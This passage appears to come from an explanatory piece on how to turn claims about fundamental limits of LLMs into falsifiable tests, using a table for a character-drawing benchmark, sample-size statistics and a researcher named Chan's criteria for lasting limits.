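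| Tools | No outside software and no human corrections |
| Task | Draw five characters in a given order, each with an unusual number of body parts |
| Success rate | The claim fails if a model gets at least 90 of 100 pictures right, with one attempt at each |
| Date | December 31, 2027 |
| Fresh tests | A program combines characters and body parts at random after the model's release, and judges don't know which model drew the pictures |

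Each line removes a way to dispute the result. Without the line on tools, a critic could reject a success because the model had used a drawing program. Without a success rate, a critic or an optimist could treat a single picture as proof. Choosing the scenes at random keeps either side from picking ones that favor its view.

The size of the test matters as well. A model that gets 80% of such pictures right has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least 90 out of 100. Claims about rare errors need far larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 answers, someone would have to check about 3,000 independent answers and find no serious mistakes.

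A claim that a limit is fundamental also needs a reason to expect it to last. Chan asks for a strong trend across models or a theorem that applies to real models, rather than a few toy examples. He also wants critics to explain why the limit would matter for the abilities that impress people about LLMs, such as writing software, and why researchers trying to remove it will fail. For the picture claim, the critic could predict that accuracy will stay low for strange scenes while it rises for equally crowded ordinary ones. If accuracy rises together for both, the critic's explanation is probably wrong, even if no model has yet reached 90%.
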